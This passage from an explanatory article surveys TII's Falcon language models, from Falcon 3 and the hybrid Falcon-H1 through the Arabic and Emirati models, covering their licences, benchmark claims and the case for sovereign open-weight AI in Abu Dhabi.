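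The 3B and 10B Falcon 3 models inherited what the 7B model had learned and then received extra training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* counts only that extra training when it lists 2 trillion training tokens for the 10B model and 100 billion for the 3B. According to NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*, the 7B version handles up to 32,000 tokens and supports English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

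TII advertised the Falcon 3 series as the world's most powerful small models. Five months later, it reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters from its next release, Falcon-H1, performed on a par with Falcon 3 7B.

### Falcon-H1: attention and state side by side

Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, has a hybrid architecture. In *Falcon-H1*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2025) describe models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 34B parameters, plus a second 1.5B version with more but narrower layers. The models support 18 languages, including Arabic, and handle texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

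Many hybrids alternate between the two mechanisms from layer to layer. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses a fixed-size memory in 18 layers and full attention in 6. Falcon-H1 instead runs both mechanisms in every layer. Its attention heads and state-space heads process the same input in parallel, and the layer then joins and mixes their outputs. The state-space heads carry the running summary, while the attention heads can look up an exact earlier token.

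Because the attention and state-space heads work in parallel, TII could choose the proportion of each freely, and it found that a relatively small share of attention was enough. The 7B model has 44 layers, each with 24 state-space heads and two sets of keys and values. Its states take 69 MB at any context length, but its attention cache grows by 45,056 bytes per token, about a third of Llama 3.1 8B's rate. Falcon-H1 therefore gives up most of Falcon Mamba's memory saving in exchange for better recall.

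TII also changed how it used training data. For Falcon Mamba it had followed the common practice of saving much of the scientific and high-quality text for the later stages. For Falcon-H1 it got better results by including the hardest mathematics and the longest texts from the beginning. It also concluded that developers overestimate the danger of a model memorising repeated text, and it reused its best sources more often.

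These small models can still take a lot of computing to train. TII trained the 34B version on about 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly the same as for Falcon 180B. The 34B model has about a fifth of the parameters, so its users need less computing power to run it.

Zuo and colleagues claim that Falcon-H1 34B matches or outperforms Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and that the 0.5B model performs about as well as a typical 7B model from 2024. TII tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. That is a fair comparison of architectures, since TII had not trained Falcon-H1 to reason at length, but someone choosing between the two models could switch the mode on.

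TII found Falcon-H1 34B up to four times faster than Qwen2.5-32B at reading long texts and eight times faster at generating them. Qwen's Transformer model was slightly faster on short texts, which TII attributed to years of optimisation of attention software. The new architecture therefore offers little extra speed for prompts of a page or two.

### Falcon-H1R 7B: spending the saving on reasoning

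A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it is well suited to an architecture that needs less compute for long texts. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) turned the 7B Falcon-H1 into a reasoning model in two stages.

The first stage of training used 3.1 million examples, including worked solutions by a stronger "teacher" model. Twelve different solutions per problem worked better than four or eight, especially for hard problems. Mixing solutions from several teachers made the model worse, perhaps because their styles of reasoning conflicted. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Most of the improvement came from the first stage.

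The headline result is 88.1% on AIME 2024, an average of about 26 correct answers on 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Chaabane and colleagues also report 83.1% on AIME 2025, 68.6% on a test of recent programming problems and 36.3% on AMO-Bench, a harder mathematics test. They describe these scores as competitive with those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B, Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and an 8B model from DeepSeek.

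Hacid went further and called this "frontier-level reasoning performance". The comparison does not support that, because the other four models are all small or medium-sized. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Falcon-H1R keeps up with models two to seven times its size.

TII got higher scores by running the model many times on each problem. A method called DeepConf starts as many as 512 chains of reasoning, stops those in which the model assigns low probabilities to the words it generates, and takes a vote among the rest. Using DeepConf, Falcon-H1R scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 while generating 38% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's 8B model. TII reports a total of under 100 million tokens, which could be more than a million per problem.

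The best practical argument for the hybrid design is probably that each chain needs less memory, so more chains can run at once. A chain of 48,000 tokens, the longest that TII used in training, takes about 2.2 GB in Falcon-H1R and would take 6.3 GB in a Transformer built like Llama 3.1 8B. Once the weights are loaded, an 80 GB chip has room for about 29 such chains with Falcon-H1R and 10 with the Transformer.

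### Where the later models stand

There is less independent evidence for each successive release. The Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R scores above come from TII's tests. The news site The Decoder reported that Falcon-H1R averaged 49.5% on four benchmarks, ahead of Qwen3-32B at 46.2%, but the chart came from TII. The Decoder also warned that benchmark scores are a poor guide to real-world performance, particularly for small models.

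Falcon 2 11B, from the older generation, scores 110 on Epoch AI's independent index. It now ranks 225th of 257 models, 57 points behind the best, though an 11B model from May 2024 would not be expected to rank near the top. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months of progress.

The leading open-weight models now come from outside the UAE. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Amazon's Ergo, the top American open-weight model, had 323, and the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi was 93 days behind the closed models, and Ergo was 177 days behind.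 Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, over thirty times as many as the largest Falcon-H1, so TII no longer competes in this class.

Nathan Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (2026) runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to a Chinese model of August 2026 and includes no Falcon model, not even the 40B or 180B. The timeline is one researcher's selection for a lecture, but it suggests that Falcon's early leaderboard positions left little lasting impression on the field.

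### The later licences

The licences became somewhat freer after Falcon 180B but did not return to plain Apache 2.0. TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) contains one licence for Falcon 2 11B, dated May 2024, and one for Falcon Mamba 7B, dated August 2024. A third, the TII Falcon License of December 2024, applies to any model that carries its notice. The three texts are nearly identical.

TII connects the December 2024 license with Falcon 3. For Falcon-H1, TII uses the name "TII Falcon License" on the product page but "Falcon LLM license" in the launch posts for Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R. Both names almost certainly refer to the December 2024 license, the only one of the three not written for a particular model.

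The biggest change from Falcon 180B is that the hosting clause is gone. A cloud company may offer these models to the public through a programming interface without asking TII. As in Apache 2.0, the copyright and patent grants are perpetual and free of royalties, and a user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent grant. The licences depart from Apache 2.0 in three sections:

- Section 4 keeps Falcon 180B's rule that anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose TII's use restrictions on the next user.
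- Section 5 binds users to the acceptable use policy, with the same four bans as in 2023, and TII can still change the policy at any time. The section also makes users responsible for anyone who uses the model on their behalf, and it covers the model's output, which nobody may use to create other works for a banned purpose.
- Section 6 requires a fixed sentence of credit in every public statement about a modified version. Users can ask TII to approve a different wording.

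NVIDIA offers its own optimised version of Falcon 3 7B as a hosted trial. The trial page, *falcon3-7b-instruct*, includes the sentence required by the new terms, stating that the model "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute".

TII calls these models open source, but under its own licences it released each of them "in Object form only". The licences define "source" as the form best suited to making changes, including the training datasets, and class a trained model as "object" form, like compiled software.

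## Arabic models and the argument for sovereign open weights, 2025 to 2026

The first Falcon models came from an Arab government but had no Arabic in their training text. TII's multilingual tests in 2023 covered only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Falcon Arabic followed on 21 May 2025, two years after Falcon 40B. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE president and secretary general of the council that oversees TII, said he was "proud to finally bring Arabic to Falcon", as Combs reported in *Falcon Arabic*. He also called the new model the best-performing language model in the Arab world. Another group in Abu Dhabi had been publishing Arabic models, called Jais, since 2023.

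### How TII added Arabic to Falcon 3

TII extended Falcon 3 7B instead of training a new model from scratch, as Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*. It started with the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Falcon 3's vocabulary suited its four European languages but split the average Arabic word into 4.54 tokens, which made Arabic text slow and expensive to process.

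TII built an Arabic vocabulary from FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset, and added 32,768 Arabic tokens to the existing 131,072. The same text took 2,170 tokens with the expanded vocabulary, 2,430 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 2,550 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

A model handles each token through an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. The new tokens had none, and random numbers would have disrupted what the model already knew. TII therefore used a method called Wechsel, which relies on a bilingual dictionary to find existing tokens close in meaning to each new one. The new token *t* starts with a weighted average of the embeddings of its neighbours *s*:

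e(*t*) = Σ sim(*t*, *s*) · e(*s*) / Σ sim(*t*, *s*)

Here sim(*t*, *s*) measures how similar the two tokens are. The Arabic word for "school" thus starts out close to the English one.

TII then pretrained the model further on 567 billion tokens, about 222 billion of them Arabic. In trial runs, the model's error jumped when 30% of the text was Arabic from the start, and it still spiked at 10%. TII instead began with 30 billion tokens that contained no Arabic, so the model could adjust to its larger vocabulary. It then raised the Arabic share in steps to about 45%.

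TII collected Arabic books, news, web pages and dialect text instead of using machine translation. Boussaha and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a saying, "your hand is in cold water", which describes someone who lives in comfort. Falcon Arabic explained it correctly, while Qwen2.5 7B gave the meaning as confusion or unease and Llama 3.1 8B as a person in need of help. This single example is hand-picked, but it shows the kind of error TII wanted to avoid.

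The adaptation was cheap. It took 3.4 days on 32 machines with Nvidia H100 chips, about a tenth of the computing that Falcon 40B had needed. With eight chips per machine, that is about 21,000 chip-hours, or about $63,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Most of the cost of such a model comes from the base model, and other developers of Arabic models had obtained theirs for free. AceGPT started from Meta's Llama, and Qatar's Fanar started from Google's Gemma.

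Boussaha and colleagues claim that Falcon Arabic outperforms models twice its size. *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*, in Middle East AI News, noted that TII had supplied all the scores and that the model was not yet on the main public leaderboard for Arabic.

### Falcon-H1 Arabic and the tests behind its ranking

In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic in sizes of 3B, 7B and 34B, using the hybrid design of Falcon-H1. According to TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), users of Falcon Arabic had found it weak on long texts, dialects, mathematics and specialist knowledge. TII trained the new models on about 300 billion tokens, with more dialect text, and raised the maximum context length from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 for the two larger sizes.

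The Falcon-H1 Arabic models averaged 61.87%, 71.47% and 75.36% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard (OALL), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*. TII reported that the 34B version beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model about twice its size. The launch text in City AM's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* called the family the most capable Arabic models developed to date.

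TII launched this leaderboard in May 2024 with Hugging Face and an Arabic AI group called 2A2I, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2*. Every model answers the same questions, so TII's involvement does not make the scores wrong, but TII's own staff have since criticised the leaderboard's quality. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) point out that it still contains some translated material and that nobody checked its questions systematically.

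Their alternative, QIMMA, starts with such a check. Two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, mark each question against ten criteria. Arabic-speaking reviewers then look at any question that scores below seven or on which the two models disagree strongly. The check removed 436 of the 14,163 questions in ArabicMMLU, a set of school and university exams that OALL also uses. Some of the discarded questions had no correct answer among the options, and others were illegible.

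QIMMA would be a good place to test the claim for Falcon-H1 Arabic, but none of the 46 models that AlQadi and colleagues list is a Falcon. Jais 2 70B, from TII's local rival, leads their main table with 65.81%. Two of the component tests allow a rough comparison with the scores that TII published in January:

| Test | Jais 2 70B | Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B |
|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture (everyday life in Arab countries) | 83% | close to 80% |
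| 3LM (science and mathematics, made by TII) | 88% | 94–96% |

TII tested the two models in separate studies, so small differences between their scores mean little. The scores suggest that Falcon-H1 Arabic is very good for its size but do not establish that it is the best Arabic model.

Dialects remained a weakness. On AraDice, a test of dialects and regional culture, the 34B model scored about 53%, slightly below the 7B model. More parameters evidently did not help, perhaps because there was too little dialect text to train on. In Khaleej Times' *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, TII's Hakim Hacid listed covering more dialects and matching the models' abilities in English among the priorities for future work.

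### Falcon-Emirati

In October 2026, TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a 7B model for the Emirati dialect built from Falcon-H1 Arabic. The training text combined authentic Emirati content, standard Arabic material on Emirati heritage, and synthetic data based on dialect resources. Al Bayan's *Technology Innovation Institute Launches "Falcon Emirati" and Arabic AI Models* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.83% on the Alyah test, the highest score among the open-source models that TII evaluated.

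TII also made this test. *Alyah* (Alkaabi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,173 multiple-choice questions on expressions, manners, poetry and heritage, which the team collected from native Emirati speakers. Language models wrote the wrong answers, and the team reviewed them. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Score on Alyah |
|---|---|
| Falcon-Emirati 7B | 84.83% |
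| Falcon-H1 Arabic 7B | 82.18% |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia) | 77.24% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 74.68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 74.60% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 65.13% |

General Arabic training accounts for most of the improvement over Falcon-H1, raising the score by 17 points. The Emirati training added another 2.65 points, or 31 questions. That second gain could be due to chance, because the difference between two scores on a test of this size has a margin of error of about three points either way.

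The list of rivals also has problems. Alkaabi and colleagues write that Jais 2 70B was the best large model, followed by Jais 2 8B and ALLaM, yet their tables leave out both Jais models. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B scored 26.00% after instruction tuning, down from 57% before it, and Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B got the same score. Most likely both models gave the same letter every time, in which case their scores would reflect a fault in the test's format rather than their knowledge of Emirati.

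Tests from outside TII would be better evidence. For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,000 exam questions into five dialects, including Emirati. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) covers financial calculations, legal questions and writing company news, which are closer to what a ministry or bank might want from a model.

The launch report says that people will use Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat, TII's chat service, and does not mention downloadable weights. Unless TII publishes the weights, other institutions cannot run the model on their own machines. Being able to do so was the main practical attraction of earlier Falcon models.

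### The case for building models at home

At the launch of Falcon-Emirati, Al Bannai argued that owning such capabilities in the UAE brings "real freedom" to keep developing them and to set the country's own priorities. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said that sovereign AI requires models that understand language as people use it every day. Hacid told Khaleej Times that Arabic should become a "first class citizen" in AI, with its speakers getting everything that English speakers get.

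Privacy is another argument for open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to a company abroad. Hacid made a similar point about Falcon-H1 in 2025, when he recommended very small models for devices where privacy is critical.

This view also has support outside the Gulf. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a government summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence, because it encodes a society's culture and history. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells the chips that countries need to follow it.

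"Sovereign" can mean that a state can run a model, change it or build it without anyone else's permission, and the arguments for sovereign models support these to different degrees. The privacy argument requires only the ability to run a model locally, which any downloaded model allows, including a Chinese or American one. The language argument requires the ability to change a model, and the Alyah scores show how much that can achieve. But Qatar's Fanar shows that a country can make an Arabic model from a foreign base. A critic could fairly ask why Abu Dhabi should pay for pretraining when Google and Alibaba release pretrained models for free.

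The best reason for the UAE to keep training its own models is that foreign companies may stop publishing theirs. No supplier can recall weights that the UAE has already copied, but the UAE cannot make a foreign company publish its next model. A team that has trained its own model can also inspect foreign models more competently and replace them if necessary. These reasons hold even if Falcon is not the best model available.

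Some evidence suggests that TII has built up this skill. Staff of the French company LightOn co-wrote the RefinedWeb paper in 2023, whereas the Falcon Arabic paper has six authors, all at TII. Hamza Alobeidli, second author of the main 2023 paper on Falcon, was still working on TII's Arabic tests in 2026. However, RefinedWeb's first author was at Hugging Face by 2024.

### What Abu Dhabi still depends on

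The ability to build models without anyone's permission is much further away. TII trained Falcon 180B on American chips in Amazon's cloud and Falcon Arabic on Nvidia's H100s. The American government controls the sale of H100s to the UAE. TII also tuned Falcon Arabic partly on Tülu 3, a public American dataset. In Al Bayan's *Emirati Research Innovations Strengthen National AI Capabilities* (2026), Hacid cited a joint laboratory with Nvidia as one of TII's successes, which does not suggest that TII is trying to do without the company.

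Distribution also depends on American companies. TII publishes its weights on Hugging Face, which Nvidia was to buy for $13 billion, according to a September 2026 headline in Asharq Al-Awsat. Nvidia would then supply both TII's chips and its main route to users.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the general version of this objection in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that publishing a model does little to spread power when a few large companies control the computing and tools needed to make one. Falcon fits this description. Holding the weights locally does protect against a sudden cut-off, since existing models would keep running on existing machines, but TII would have trouble training the next generation and replacing chips as they failed.

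### Why give the weights away?

The arguments for building a model at home don't require a state to publish it, because Abu Dhabi could keep Falcon on government servers and have the same freedom, privacy and command of Arabic. Hacid gave separate reasons for openness in November 2026, saying that sharing models, tests and research builds trust, attracts talent and lets others build on the results. When Falcon-H1 came out, Al Bannai presented openness as a matter of access, promising AI "that works for everyone—not just the few" in a statement that Aletihad printed.

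The UAE also releases open weights to gain influence abroad. A small country gains attention from a model that researchers anywhere can download, and Falcon 40B brought TII more attention than a private government system could have. But foreign governments that adopt Falcon gain less independence than the UAE does, because TII can still change the acceptable use policy that binds them.

Publishing a model costs little once it exists, and TII does not depend on licence fees. Training is expensive. Falcon 180B needed roughly 8.7 million chip-hours if its chips ran as fast as Falcon 40B's, which would come to about $17 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The price Amazon actually charged is not public. The estimate excludes salaries and trial runs, but a rich state can easily afford the total.

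Abu Dhabi also set up two organisations around the models. AI71, a company launched in 2023, sells products based on Falcon, so the free weights can serve as advertising for its paid services. The Falcon Foundation, announced in February 2024 with a commitment of $300 million, was meant to support open-source AI more widely.

### Who uses Falcon?

TII said in May 2025 that its Falcon models had passed 55 million downloads. The figure shows interest in the models but not how many people use them. A single company's servers may download the same files each time they start, and many people who download a model try it only once.

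Named deployments would be more convincing. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement announced in 2023 that TAMM, the emirate's platform for government services, would pilot Falcon-based models from AI71, but the announcement preceded any results. TII has also named AgriLLM, an advice service for farmers developed with the Gates Foundation. When Hacid discussed government services and clinical records in November 2026, he described what Falcon-Emirati and TII's new speech model could do but gave no example of an office already using them.

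Derived models are another sign of adoption, and Falcon does poorly on this measure in its own region. Boussaha and colleagues list Arabic models that other developers adapted from existing ones, and they name Llama and Gemma as the bases. Even the makers of Jais in Abu Dhabi based one of their model families on Meta's Llama. The main reason is probably that Falcon had no Arabic to build on before 2025. As a result, TII missed the period when many Arabic developers chose their base model.

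### Abu Dhabi's other model builders

TII is one of several institutions in Abu Dhabi that publish language models. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chipmaker Cerebras released Jais in 2023. They trained it from scratch on Arabic, English and code, so Abu Dhabi had an open Arabic model well before Falcon supported Arabic. Jais 3 followed in October 2026, two and a half weeks after Falcon-Emirati. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) names MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 as its developers. Like Falcon-Emirati, Jais 3 is intended to master Arabic dialects.

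MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models takes openness furthest. In September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with their weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. Bayoumi (2026), in *Mohamed bin Zayed University Launches 6 AI Models for the World*, lists the intended uses:

| K2 Horizon model | Intended use |
|---|---|
| 0.9B | Watches and smart glasses |
| 3.7B and 7B | Phones and other devices |
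| 32B, and a 36B model that uses 4B at a time | An organisation's own servers |
| 375B model that uses 23B at a time | Demanding business applications |

The two models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less computation, but all their weights must still be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes 750 GB, more than the eight-chip machine TII suggested for Falcon 180B can hold. K2 Horizon therefore covers both the small devices TII now favours and the large systems it gave up after 2023.

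These projects share the government's general aim of making Abu Dhabi known for AI, but they do not look like one coordinated plan. TII and MBZUAI both offer a 7B model and one of just over 30B. Both have worked on Arabic dialects, and each has helped create a separate Arabic leaderboard. This duplication divides scarce specialists and computing time between teams with similar goals, though a defender could call it useful competition and a hedge against one team's mistakes, and a wealthy state can afford it.

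The institutions also differ on what outsiders should be able to do. With K2 Horizon, a university in Cairo could look for bias in the training text, remove some of it and train again from an intermediate version. The same university can adapt the finished weights of Falcon-H1 Arabic, but it has to rely on TII's description of what went into them.
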